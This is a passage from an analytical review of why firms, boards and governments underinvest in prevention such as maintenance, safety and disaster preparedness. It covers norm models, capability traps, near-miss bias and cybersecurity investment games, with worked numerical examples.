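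The effect is easiest to follow in a simple version of the model. Let a be the number of maintenance jobs that a plant manager postpones each month. Each postponed job raises the manager's bonus by an amount b, and the discomfort of postponing grows with the distance between a and what seems normal, n. The manager chooses a to maximise

b × a − ½ × (a − n)²

which gives a = n + b. What seems normal is a mixture of the manager's own standard, p, and the average among colleagues, ā, where s is the weight on colleagues:

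n = (1 − s) × p + s × ā

If all the managers are alike, each of them ends up at the average, so a = ā. Solving the two equations then gives

a = p + b ÷ (1 − s)

Suppose that each manager's own standard is to postpone nothing (p = 0), that the bonus alone leads each manager to postpone 4 jobs (b = 4), and that the weight on colleagues' behaviour is one half (s = 1/2). Once the average is 4, postponing seems more normal, so each manager postpones 2 more jobs, then 1 more, and so on up to a total of 8. If the weight on colleagues were three quarters, the total would be 16.

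A firm that tried out the bonus on one manager among many would therefore see 4 postponed jobs a month and conclude that the harm was tolerable. If it then extended the bonus to everyone, each manager would postpone twice as many. The damage could also outlast the bonus. If managers judge what is normal by what their colleagues did last year, each will still postpone 4 jobs a month in the first year after the bonus is abolished, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. The effect of a reward for finished maintenance would spread in the same way, which could benefit the firm.

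Fischer and Huddart show that such norms can determine whether a firm should keep employees in one organisation or split them into two. This adds a possible reason for separating maintenance from production, besides the difficulty of setting incentives across several tasks, because maintenance staff who mostly see each other may not pick up the production side's habits. They also find that firms can face a costly selection problem when they can't tell which employees are most sensitive to norms. Abernethy, Bouwens and colleagues (2023), in *Altruism, social norms, and incentive contract design*, extend the model to managers who care about others to different degrees, and ask how a firm should then set bonuses and choose performance measures.

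Under this model, when Merriman and Sen's participants put cost savings first, they may have been following a norm that years of cost-based bonuses had created in their workplaces. Changing the pay for a few hypothetical decisions in one experiment would not change that norm.

### Energy savings that plants turn down

Energy-saving projects such as the new motors are a useful comparison because their benefit is also an avoided cost, but one an engineer can calculate in advance. If plants still turn down profitable energy projects, rare events and unseen benefits cannot fully explain why organisations underinvest in prevention.

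The US Department of Energy sponsors energy audits that give small and medium-sized manufacturers a list of recommended projects. In *Information programs for technology adoption*, Anderson and Newell (2004) found that plants adopted about half of these projects. The plants' decisions implied hurdle rates (the lowest yearly return a firm will accept on an investment) of 50 to 100%. In an earlier version of the study, Anderson and Newell (2002) estimated that most plants wanted their money back within 15 months, a return of at least 80% a year.

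That is a very demanding standard. If equipment lasts ten years and the firm's cost of capital is 10% a year, an investment breaks even when it saves about 16 cents a year for each dollar invested. A firm that insists on 80 cents will stop investing even though the next dollar would still save almost five dollars in today's money.

The plants also responded 40% more strongly to a project's initial cost than to its annual savings. Yet halving the cost and doubling the annual savings have the same effect on the simple payback period (cost divided by annual savings). *Evidence of Biases in the Adoption of Energy Efficiency Initiatives*, a seminar paper based on more than 100,000 recommendations to over 13,000 firms, describes the managers as myopic for a similar reason.

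Some explanations are less critical of the managers. An auditor's estimate may leave out production lost while the new equipment is installed, or staff time spent organising the work. Anderson and Newell found signs that unmeasured features of the projects influenced the decisions. Small firms may also be short of cash. The high hurdle rates were consistent with the investment criteria that small and medium-sized firms use, so the plants may have held energy savings to no stricter a standard than other investments.

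Those explanations account less well for another finding from the same audits. Muthulingam, Corbett and colleagues (2013), in *Energy Efficiency in Small and Medium-Sized Manufacturing Firms*, found that the order in which auditors listed recommendations affected which ones firms adopted, even though a project's place on the list doesn't change what it costs to install. The seminar paper reports this effect in an analysis designed to deal with problems such as auditors listing the most attractive projects first, which would produce the same pattern without any mistake by managers. Lists ordered from quickest to slowest payback produced higher potential energy savings for the money firms invested. Giving managers more options discouraged them only slightly.

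High hurdle rates and undervalued indirect benefits can do much more harm together than separately. The relief valves from the first example cost $400,000 and reduce the firm's expected loss by $500,000 a year, so they pay for themselves in under ten months and would pass a 15-month payback rule. A manager who perceived only half of that benefit would still see a return of more than 60% a year, which would satisfy any ordinary standard. But if the same manager applied the 15-month rule, they would reject the valves, because the payback would appear to take over 19 months. The new motors would pass because their savings of $450,000 a year are visible on a bill.

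### Managers choosing safety measures

Direct evidence about accidents is much scarcer. The Behavioural Insights Team's *EAST for Health & Safety* (2019) describes a case in which safety managers received an email saying that their organisation had more accidents than its sector's average. Accidents then became less frequent for a while. Writing to employees about safety where they worked had a stronger effect, which also lasted longer.

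The email conveyed a descriptive norm by showing managers what was usual among organisations like theirs. Managers may also have learned from it that their sites were more dangerous than they had thought, which would be a reason to act even if they did not care what others did. Organisations with unusually many accidents in one year tend to have fewer in the next, with or without an email, so measuring its effect requires a comparison with similar organisations that received no email. The stronger result from writing to employees suggests that workplace safety depends only partly on how the manager values it.

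The closest direct test of how managers value prevention is Hochmuth's (2021) doctoral dissertation at Western Michigan University. Hochmuth ran two survey experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, each with 75 people whom the site listed as managers. Participants read about imaginary work areas and rated how likely they would be to adopt a safety measure. Hochmuth varied the measure's cost and the percentage of observed behaviour and conditions rated safe. The second experiment also varied the possible injury (an amputation, a strain or sprain, or a cut or puncture wound).

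The managers were less likely to adopt the measure when it cost more and when the area was already safer, and the type of injury also made a significant difference. These sensible responses are evidence against the idea that managers ignore safety information, at least when they are shown it along with the price.

The second experiment weakly suggests that the managers did not weigh this information as an expected loss. A given rise in the chance of injury adds far more to the expected loss when the injury is an amputation than when it is a sprain, so managers who reasoned this way would react more strongly to the percentage of safe behaviour when amputations were at stake. Hochmuth found no significant interaction of this kind, which is what one would expect if the managers treated danger and severity as separate points for or against a measure. However, with only 75 participants, the experiment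 could easily have missed an interaction, and a percentage of safe behaviour is not the same as a probability of injury.

Hochmuth's managers risked no money of their own and had no rival project to fund. Their choices show that demand for a safety measure falls as its price rises, but not whether managers buy too little of it. An experimenter could test that by repeating Merriman and Sen's design with the two proposals from the plant. Participants would choose between motors and relief valves with the same expected bonus, but the bonus for the valves would depend on accidents not happening.

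## Why does prevention earn less credit than repair or progress?

A plant manager who knows exactly what relief valves are worth may still not buy them if the people who decide on budgets and promotions give little credit for doing so. Most of the evidence on how outsiders judge prevention comes from medicine and politics, where researchers have asked members of the public to rate cures and preventive measures, and have compared government spending with how people vote.

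### Prevention and cure

Meertens, Van de Gaar and colleagues (2013), in *Prevention praised, cure preferred*, asked 82 Dutch train passengers to read about an imaginary professor's breakthrough against lung cancer. About half read about a course that helps smokers to quit, and the rest read about an operation for people who already had the disease. The course cost €375 a person and saved one participant in 40, while the operation cost €3,750 and saved one patient in four. Both cost €15,000 for each life saved.

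To check whether the passengers simply valued surgery above behavioural training, the researchers ran a second study online with 122 people, replacing the training with an anti-smoking pill. The table shows the average ratings from people who read about only one of the two options.

| | Prevention | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Appreciation out of 5, first study | 3.18 | 3.77 |
| Appreciation out of 5, second study | 3.31 | 3.76 |
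| Share of the cost that insurance should cover, first study | 47% | 63% |
| Share of the cost that insurance should cover, second study | 56% | 78% |

Participants also considered the operation more urgent, and in both studies this explained part of the difference in appreciation. The evidence for that explanation is only correlational, so people who admired the operation for another reason may also have called it urgent. The operation cost €3,750, ten times as much as prevention. Participants may have wanted insurance to cover more of that bill because fewer patients could pay it themselves, but this wouldn't explain why participants thought more highly of the operation.

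Meertens and colleagues reply that real-life prevention involves such differences, because it has to reach many people who would never have fallen ill. The same is true of relief valves, since most plants that buy them would not have had an explosion without them.

The preference reversed when participants were asked which of the two options should get more insurance money. On a scale from 1 (prevention) to 5 (cure), the averages were 2.68 and 2.55, both slightly towards prevention. Corso and colleagues had earlier found the same reversal for food-borne illness. People who considered only one programme would pay far more if it offered treatment rather than prevention, but over 70% chose prevention when asked to pick between two programmes with equal costs and benefits.

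In the first Dutch study, however, the preference for prevention came entirely from people who had just read about the operation. Their reported average was 1.92, while those who had read about the course leaned slightly towards the operation, with an average of 3.36. Each group favoured the option it hadn't read about, which the question described as having "very good results" without giving a price. The lean towards prevention was stronger, so some overall preference for it remains, but a fair test would have given everyone the full facts about both options.

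The reversal matters for budgets because firms often consider repair and prevention separately. When a pump fails, the finance director sees the request for a new one on its own, and it is obviously urgent. A request to replace pumps that still work may also arrive on its own, but it would not seem urgent. If the firm compared the two requests, with the expected loss beside each, prevention might do better.

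Comparing prevention directly with cure does seem to help prevention in a larger and more careful experiment. In *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions*, Meulman, Rotteveel and colleagues (2026) had 614 Dutch adults make 12 choices, each between two health programmes. The programmes differed in how many healthy years they added (between 10,000 and 50,000), how rich and poor shared the gains, how much they raised insurance premiums, and whether they prevented or cured disease. The results imply that people would choose prevention over an otherwise identical cure about 57% of the time. The cure would have to add about 12,000 more healthy years to be equally attractive.

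The preference for prevention is real but modest, and it isn't universal. Meulman and colleagues cite a Canadian experiment using the same method in which people were less likely to choose prevention. They also cite a Swedish study in which more people refused to pay anything extra for prevention than for cure, although the average amount people would pay was 85% higher for prevention.

### Leaders who promise progress

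Promotion is another form of credit, and people who promise to keep things running seem to be at a disadvantage there too. In *Bias Toward Progress-Oriented Leaders*, Ecker, Weitzel and Lammers (2025) report six preregistered experiments (the plans were recorded in advance) with 3,324 people. In the first, participants read about an imaginary country that needed to make progress, maintain what it had or protect itself from threats, then judged three candidates who each stood for one of these goals.

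Participants preferred the progress candidate even when the country plainly needed maintenance. They understood this need, because they put the money into maintenance when they divided the country's budget themselves (Dolan, 2025, *Researchers uncover a stubbornly persistent bias for progress-oriented leaders*).

In the next experiment, participants played an investment game in which they could earn real money. Maintenance paid better, and participants invested in it when they made the decision themselves. But when they chose a leader for their group, they picked the one who favoured progress. In two further experiments, people preferred a maintenance agenda when they saw it without a leader's name. When leaders put forward the same policies, that preference disappeared in one experiment and reversed in the other.

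Ecker and colleagues first suspected that people expect progress-oriented leaders to work harder, but describing the leaders as equally hard-working made no difference. The final experiment suggested instead that participants assumed a progress-oriented leader would also look after maintenance, while a maintenance-oriented leader would do nothing else. When told that the progress-oriented leader had no interest in maintenance, participants preferred the maintenance-oriented leader.

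This makes the choice reasonable for anyone who expects one leader to do both jobs and the other to do only one. That expectation may be wrong, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a reason to doubt it wherever a firm pays its leaders for output and cannot measure upkeep. The participants were all in the United States or Britain and knew little else about these fictional leaders. "Maintenance" here also meant sustaining what already works, whereas security and accident prevention are closer to protection, so the bias may be larger or smaller for them.

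### What voters reward

Elections provide evidence from real decisions. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in about 3,100 American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, adjusting for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, while spending on preparedness produced no detectable gain. Over roughly the same period, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

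Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. A 1% increase in it over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so each extra dollar averted

(0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion) ÷ (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

of damage in a single cycle. Adding later cycles, with allowances for interest and wear, brings the total to about $15. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average, and the next dollar would probably avert less. Still, if $15 is about right, the next dollar would have to be worth only a fifteenth of the average before the government had reason to stop.

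The reason voters gave no credit for preparedness is less clear. They ignored preparedness projects of all sizes, even those the government started and finished within one presidential term. Relief in the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, which is evidence against simple short-sightedness as the explanation.

Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. Voters may therefore have rewarded relief more than preparedness because it sent them money, rather than because they prefer cure to prevention.

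*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do want prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would prioritise preventing disasters over relief, and 20% would prioritise relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In real referendums, voters approved nine of eleven measures devoted to disaster preparedness (82%), compared with 75% of similar measures on all subjects.

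Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters don't reward preparedness at elections because they rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. A result from Healy and Malhotra fits this. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other differences between the counties, so they treat this as suggestive.

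A weakness of the survey is that it presented prevention alongside relief, which is how Meertens and colleagues got people to favour prevention. The result for governors holds when the analysis includes only the first governor each respondent rated, but by then respondents had already compared the two kinds of spending. However, before the survey mentioned either kind, 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief. So voters probably do care about prevention, but they may not know who has provided it.

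### Leaders who want to look competent

People who want prevention can still discourage it by how they judge their leaders. *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models a policymaker whose ability and actions nobody can observe, so the public decides whether to keep the policymaker based on results. If a crisis is rare enough, the policymaker neglects prevention, even when the crisis could be catastrophic, and works on whatever will look good if no crisis comes.

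A simplified example shows why. Suppose a plant has a 2% chance of an explosion this year, which would cost $50 million unless the plant contains it. The manager has time for one project. Working on output raises the chance of a good year from 40% to 70%, and a good year is worth an extra $1 million. Working on preparation raises the chance of containing an explosion from 20% to 70%. Head office keeps the manager after a good year or, if there is an explosion, after a contained one. The manager's chances of keeping the job are

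Output: 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 69%

Preparation: 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 41%

The firm would gain an expected $500,000 from preparation and $294,000 from work on output, but the manager chooses output. A costlier explosion would not change this choice, because the cost does not affect the manager's chance of keeping the job. The manager would switch to preparation only if the probability of an explosion were above 37.5%. The problem arises only when the manager's work is hidden, so head office could correct it by checking what the manager did.

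Warning people about a danger carries a different risk to a leader's reputation. *The Problem of Prevention* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) models an official who receives a private signal about whether the risk of a disaster is high or low. The signal is accurate if the official is competent and unrelated to the actual risk if the official is incompetent. Voters re-elect the official if events make them more confident that the official is competent.

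Suppose the chance of disaster during the official's term is 40% if the risk is high and 10% if it is low, with the two equally likely at the start. Voters initially think there is a 50% chance that the official is competent. If they take the official's statement as honest, their confidence afterwards will be as follows.

| | No disaster | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Official announced a high risk | 44% | 62% |
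| Official announced a low risk | 55% | 29% |

An official who knows that the risk is high also knows that there will probably be no disaster. The official has a 40% chance of re-election after announcing a high risk and a 60% chance after announcing a low one. The voters here are right to treat a quiet term as evidence against the warning, because a quiet term is slightly more likely if the warning was wrong, so they are not falling for the preparedness paradox.

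Benoît and Dubra apply this to the New Orleans levees before Hurricane Katrina. Based on the historical record, the chance of a Category 5 hurricane there was 2.4% in four years, so leaving the levees alone was likely to help a politician win re-election, even though it was a poor risk for the city to take. If a disaster is more likely than not even when the risk is low, the incentive reverses, and an official does better to announce a high risk regardless of the private evidence. Officials can more easily be honest when their terms are long and include many similar events, which suggests that the problem is much smaller for minor accidents than for explosions.

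A warning can also look self-serving. In Gailmard and Patty's (2019) model, *Preventing Prevention*, rational voters know that politicians spend too little on preventing disasters but re-elect them anyway, because they cannot see the politicians' motives. *Who Do You Trust?* describes an experiment on a related kind of distrust, in which a leader told participants what it would cost to prevent a simulated disaster. Participants could then pay to prevent it, and they paid less when the leader could profit by exaggerating. A board may similarly distrust a head of security whose department grows with every threat it reports, sometimes with good reason.

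### Paying too much for prevention

The same judges sometimes reward excessive prevention. Healy and Malhotra suspect this happened with American airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because passengers see security checks every time they fly.

*Preferences for Prevention* (2023) describes a more general mechanism called cost conflation, in which people assume that an expensive problem must have an expensive solution. In an experiment with real payments, participants believed this even when the researchers told them otherwise. They paid too little to prevent small disasters, which therefore happened, and too much to prevent large ones that had a cheap solution. Emphasising the damage could also backfire, because some disasters then seemed too big to solve. Opening a request for relief valves with the $50 million explosion is therefore risky. The finance director may assume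 that a real solution costs far more than $400,000, and either approve something extravagant or decide that valves can't be enough.

Leaders who concentrate on avoiding losses can also harm their teams. *Preventing Success* (2022) reports an experiment in which 84 teams of five worked through a simulation. The researchers used selection and training to give some leaders a "prevention focus", the psychological term for a concern with avoiding losses. These leaders were more likely to overrule their teams' good decisions, and their teams' performance improved less. The data supported two explanations, that these teams explored fewer opportunities and that they were in a less positive mood.

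This is evidence against putting an anxious person in charge of finding opportunities. It is weak evidence about whether a firm buys too many relief valves, because a prevention focus is an attitude and not an amount of preventive work. The leaders may also have differed in other ways, since they were chosen partly by temperament. But the evidence gives boards one sound reason to hesitate before promoting the most cautious candidate, and it complicates simple advice to reward people for prevention.

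### From patients and voters to boards

None of these studies observed a company's board. The reputation models apply best to boards, because they require only that someone judges a leader by results over a period too short to reveal a rare danger. A chief executive who stays for five years will usually leave before a rare accident happens. But directors, unlike most voters, can send in an inspector or ask how many maintenance jobs are overdue, so the models describe only boards that look at nothing beyond profits and accident figures.

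Organisations probably share the preference for cure, but in a weaker form. A broken pump is urgent, but it arouses less sympathy than a cancer patient. Directors also see many proposals side by side when they approve an annual budget, although emergency repairs are more likely to reach them separately. When directors choose a chief executive, they know more about the candidates than Ecker and colleagues' participants did. They can check whether a candidate who promises growth maintained earlier plants well, but they may not think to do so if they assume that such a person handles everything.

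The voting results are the hardest to apply to organisations, because voters rewarded relief paid to individuals, and directors don't personally receive the money a firm spends on repairs.

A finding about politicians may be more relevant to executives. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor showing that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. Executives could misjudge their boards in the same way and neglect preventive work that directors would gladly reward. A board that suspects this can say that it values prevention, but a statement alone may not convince people, as in Felo and colleagues' experiment.

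## Why do delays and quiet periods lead managers to cut prevention?

Even when a board wants prevention, managers decide each month how much time and money to give it. They learn from results, and the results of prevention come late. A plant that stops maintaining its machines will produce more this month, because the machines keep running while the mechanics do other work. The breakdowns come later, when other things have changed too, so they are harder to trace to the skipped maintenance. If the accidents being prevented are rare, none may happen while the same manager is in charge.

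### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe how this delay can worsen a whole organisation's performance. The title quotes an engineer at a car company. They start with capability, which in a factory means the usable output from an hour of work. Capability grows when people spend time on maintenance, training and removing the causes of defects, and declines when they don't. When output falls short of the target, managers can respond in two ways.

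Managers can respond to a production shortfall by getting people to work harder or to work smarter. If they press people to spend more time on production, output rises almost at once and the shortfall shrinks. Working smarter means having people find out why machines fail or parts come out wrong. This makes every later hour more productive, but it takes months for a simple machine and can take years for something as complicated as product development, and some attempts fail.

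The two responses compete for limited hours. People under pressure first give up their breaks and evenings. When those run out, they take shortcuts, skipping maintenance or training to spend the time on production. Shortcuts also raise output quickly, because machines don't wear out as soon as maintenance stops.

Taking time from maintenance and improvement raises output at first, but capability later falls and the shortfall returns. Managers press harder, people skip more maintenance and capability falls again. This downward cycle is the capability trap. Repenning and Sterman call the underlying loop the reinvestment loop, because it can also run the other way, with more reliable machines leaving people more time to improve them.

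### A machine without maintenance

Suppose a team has 40 hours a month for one machine and spends 36 of them running it and 4 maintaining it. Output equals production hours multiplied by capability, which starts at 1, so the team makes 36 units a month. The manager then moves all 40 hours to production, and capability starts to fall by 5% a month. Output in month m is

40 × 0.95^(m − 1)

| Month | Output with maintenance | Output without maintenance | Total gained or lost so far by cutting maintenance |
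|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 40.0 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 36 | 36.1 | +6.1 |
| 4 | 36 | 34.3 | +4.4 |
| 5 | 36 | 32.6 | +1.0 |
| 6 | 36 | 31.0 | −4.1 |
| 12 | 36 | 22.8 | −64.3 |

After three months the team has produced 5.6% more than it would have under the old maintenance schedule. Total output is still slightly ahead after five months, so anyone who judges the manager on that period will think that cutting maintenance was right, but over the full year the team produces 15% less.

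A manager who is promoted after month five leaves the problem to a successor. If the successor immediately restores the four hours of maintenance, output drops from 32.6 to 27.9, and the successor appears to have caused the fall.

Recovery is harder still after a year of skipped maintenance. Suppose that eight hours of maintenance a month, twice the old amount, would raise capability by 5% a month. In month thirteen the team would make 17.3 units, compared with 21.6 if it kept skipping maintenance. It would stay behind for three months before pulling ahead, and would need thirteen months to restore capability to its original level. Managers who are already missing their targets will find those first three months hard to defend.

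The slower the damage, the longer it stays hidden. If capability fell by 20% a month, the gain in total output would be gone by the end of the second month, and the manager would probably notice. At 1% a month, total output would stay ahead for 22 months. (Cutting maintenance is not always a mistake. If the firm plans to scrap the machine within five months, it should stop maintaining it.)

### How managers come to blame workers

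Repenning and Sterman argue that experience often teaches managers the wrong lesson about prevention, because people look for causes close in time and place to the effect. When a machine makes defective parts, managers may blame the operator standing next to it rather than a maintenance budget cut made months earlier in another building.

Suppose managers decide that workers are slacking and demand six more hours of production a week from each of them. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. Managers see six more hours of production, so they think people were wasting three times as much time as they really were. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error. When output falls again months later, managers conclude that the workers are slacking again and repeat the remedy that seemed to work last time.

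Workers make the mistake worse by hiding what they skip. Engineers at one firm called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that somebody else's defects would be discovered first. Managers who find out have a real reason to distrust their workers, and they respond by demanding more reports and reviews, which leave even less time for improvement. The firm also starts to depend on people who rescue late projects, and it promotes them. Once promoted, they favour others like themselves, so a firm that gives prevention too little credit may become worse at it over time.

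### Evidence from factories and refineries

Repenning and Sterman developed the theory from more than a dozen case studies in industries including telecommunications, semiconductors, chemicals, oil and cars, combining interviews and observation with company records. Their simulations of the theory reproduce a short gain followed by a lasting loss. This shows that the loops can produce the pattern, but not how often they do in practice.

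*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) examines two improvement programmes led by the same executive at an American carmaker's electronic components division. It draws on 64 interviews with 56 people there. One programme cut the average time to manufacture a product from about fifteen days to less than one, and made two of five planned new factories unnecessary. The other, meant to speed up product development, achieved few of its aims. Engineers had to learn new tools and document their designs for reuse on top of all their existing work, but managers blamed the poor results on the engineers' lack of discipline.

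The two programmes differed in how soon people could see results. In the pilot factory, manufacturing time fell by more than half in the first year, whereas a single development project takes years. This fits the theory, and because both programmes had the same leader, a difference in leadership can't be the explanation. But the programmes differed in many other ways, and Repenning and Sterman built the theory partly from these interviews, so they cannot also use the interviews to test it.

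They also give reasons besides delay why managers prefer correcting defects to preventing them. A pile of faulty parts is in everyone's way, while its cause may be invisible. An hour of repair has a more certain result than an hour spent looking for a cause. Managers also want to recover the money they have already put into the faulty parts, although it is gone whatever they do.

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance, per dollar of plant value, than the best firms in its industry, yet its plants were available for 10 to 15% less of the time. Repenning and Sterman trace this to earlier cost-cutting. Mechanics had to repair whatever broke, so the cuts fell on planned maintenance, which led to more breakdowns. A firm can therefore spend too much on maintenance overall but too little on prevention, and an accountant who looked only at the total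 would recommend another cut.

Some Du Pont plants then adopted a programme to restore planned maintenance. Their direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants outside the programme rose by 7%. Du Pont did not choose the plants at random, so those that joined may already have had better managers.

At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, a similar programme raised maintenance costs by 30% in its first six months. The average time between pump failures later rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent $5,000 to stop the refinery burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years, which suggests that firms don't always buy prevention that pays for itself. However, BP announced during the programme that it would close the refinery, so the staff who stayed had an unusually strong reason to make the programme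 work.

### Playing a security budget again and again

In *Decision-making and biases in cybersecurity capability development*, Jalali, Siegel and Madnick (2018) used a game to compare the results of different security budgets, which a real firm can't do because it can't rerun a year. Players managed an imaginary company for five simulated years and tried to make the largest total profit. Each year they could put up to 5% of the information technology budget into each of three capabilities: preventing attacks, detecting them and recovering from them. Capabilities took time to build, and money spent on them earned no immediate profit.

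The same five attacks came at the same times in every run of the first level, while on the second their timing and severity were random. Players had ten minutes on each level and could restart as often as they liked. Those who invested early made less profit at first and more later.

The players were 38 professionals, who averaged 15 years' experience in information technology and security, and 29 master's students with none. In 1,479 completed runs, the two groups' best scores did not differ significantly on either level. Jalali and colleagues conclude that the professionals understood the delays no better than the students.

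That conclusion is a little too strong. With groups this size, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. The students also had more chances to reach a high score, with a median of 12 runs on each level against about 9 for the professionals. The comparison could therefore have missed a moderate advantage from experience.

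Jalali and colleagues also report that only the professionals improved significantly with repeated play. But the correlation between the number of runs and the best score was 0.35 on the first level and 0.32 on the second among professionals, and 0.39 and 0.34 among students. A correlation of 0.39 in a group of 29 is significant by the standard test (p ≈ 0.04), so the figures do not show that professionals learned more. They also don't show that anyone learned, because a person who sets budgets at random will usually have a better best score after twelve attempts than after six.

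Players may not have carried what they did learn from one level to the next. The professionals whose scores rose fastest on the first level were among those who improved least on the second. Some reversal would happen by chance, but these professionals may also have learned when the five attacks came rather than how to prepare for attacks in general.

*Enhancing cybersecurity capability investments* (Pigola, Da Costa and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment of the same kind, with 3,808 runs from 119 people. The learning curves of experienced and inexperienced players differed only slightly. Both groups could learn to invest ahead of attacks through repeated play, but both still left gaps in their defences. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021) used a different security game and found that security experts did no better than managers or board-level executives, and that mixing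 kinds of expertise in a team did not help.

These experiments had similar results, which makes it more believable that managers learn poorly about prevention from experience alone. Even after years in the job, a manager has seen few complete cycles of investing, waiting and seeing the result, and a real firm goes through each cycle only once. The games are weaker evidence that firms underinvest, because the researchers decided how much early investment would pay. MIT CAMS's *Combatting The Risk Reward Paradox to Manage Cyber Risk* describes a later simulation in which the best strategy began with prevention and produced 30% fewer compromised systems but only 6% more profit. A manager who looked only at profit could easily miss an advantage that small.

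### Near misses that count as successes

Some quiet years include a warning in the form of a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not, such as a gas leak that meets no spark. Suppose a manager thinks a plant is equally likely to be sound, with a 5% chance of a leak each year, or run-down, with a 20% chance. One leak in ten catches fire at either kind of plant. A leak without a fire is four times as likely at a run-down plant, so it should raise the manager's belief that the plant is run-down from 50% to 80%. A manager who records only that there was no fire will instead lower that belief slightly, to 49.6%.

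People seem to treat near misses as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about equally after a near miss and after a success, and significantly differently after a failure. The outcome therefore affected their judgement more than the risk the manager had taken.

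In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave only some participants information about near misses. Those participants chose a riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If managers behave the same way, a manager could quote the correct probability of an explosion and still act as if it were lower.

A near miss can justify confidence when it shows that a safeguard works. If pressure rises and the relief valve opens as designed, the manager has reason to trust the valve, but also to worry about the pressure. It is a mistake to be similarly reassured by an event in which only luck prevented harm. Dillon and Tinsley's participants judged situations that were described to them, so the experiments do not show how often managers make this mistake when they know the plant and its safeguards well.

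### Rare events and fading attention

Even managers who record every event correctly will usually underestimate how often a rare one happens. If a serious incident happens in 5% of years and many managers each look back over ten years, about 60% of them will have seen none. The other 40% will have seen at least one, which suggests a rate of 10% or more. The managers' estimates are right on average, but most are too low. The same shortage of evidence makes five quiet years a poor test of relief valves.

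In a laboratory study, *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by sampling its outcomes. Those who sampled gave rare outcomes too little weight in their choices, while those who read the odds gave them too much. Part of the difference arose because many people took such small samples that they never saw the rare outcome. A manager who relies on memory may therefore give too little weight to a rare accident at a plant, while one who reads a risk assessment of the same plant may give it too much.

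People also tend to give recent events extra weight, which makes attention rise and fall. Suppose a firm's estimate of its annual risk is 80% last year's estimate and 20% what happened this year, counting an accident as 1 and a quiet year as 0. The true risk is 5%, and so is the firm's estimate. After an accident the estimate jumps to

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 24%

and each quiet year then reduces it by a fifth. It stays above the true risk for seven quiet years and falls below it in the eighth. If the firm sets its safety budget by this estimate, it will spend too much for several years and then too little until the next accident. About two thirds of accidents will come during a period when the estimate is too low, because the chance of at least eight quiet years in a row is 66%.

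*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) describes this kind of swing in firms. After a serious error, a firm pays more attention to safety, but that attention fades with time. Some fading is reasonable, because the firm may have fixed the cause or overreacted at first, as in the first seven years of the example. Fading attention becomes a problem when the firm also abandons the precautions that were preventing further errors.

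### Why cutting prevention ends in disaster only sometimes

Managers would soon stop cutting prevention if it were always ruinous, but firms that sacrifice long-term investment to meet short-term targets often do well. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) starts from this puzzle. It cites a survey in which 78% of managers admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings, and accounting studies in which firms that met earnings expectations tended to perform better. It also cites cases in which short-term pressure appears to have done severe damage.

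In one model, a firm divides its effort between earning revenue now and building capability, which wears away without investment. When revenue drops, managers shift some effort towards earning revenue. Capability always recovers if this response is mild, but a stronger response creates a tipping threshold, a level of capability below which the firm keeps declining.

A simple case shows where the threshold comes from. Let c be capability as a share of its best level, and suppose that effort and capability matter equally to revenue, as they do in the simulations. Managers who respond as strongly as the model allows will devote to revenue a share of effort equal to

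u = 1 ÷ (2 × √c)

up to a maximum of 100%. The remaining effort builds capability at a rate of 2 × (1 − u), and wear removes it at a rate of c. At the best level, u is one half and the two rates are equal. If a bad year halves capability, managers devote 71% of effort to revenue. The rest builds capability at a rate of 0.59, faster than wear removes it at 0.50, so the firm recovers. If capability falls to 0.3, managers devote 91% of effort to revenue, and the rate of building is only 0.17. Capability falls further, which makes them neglect it even more.

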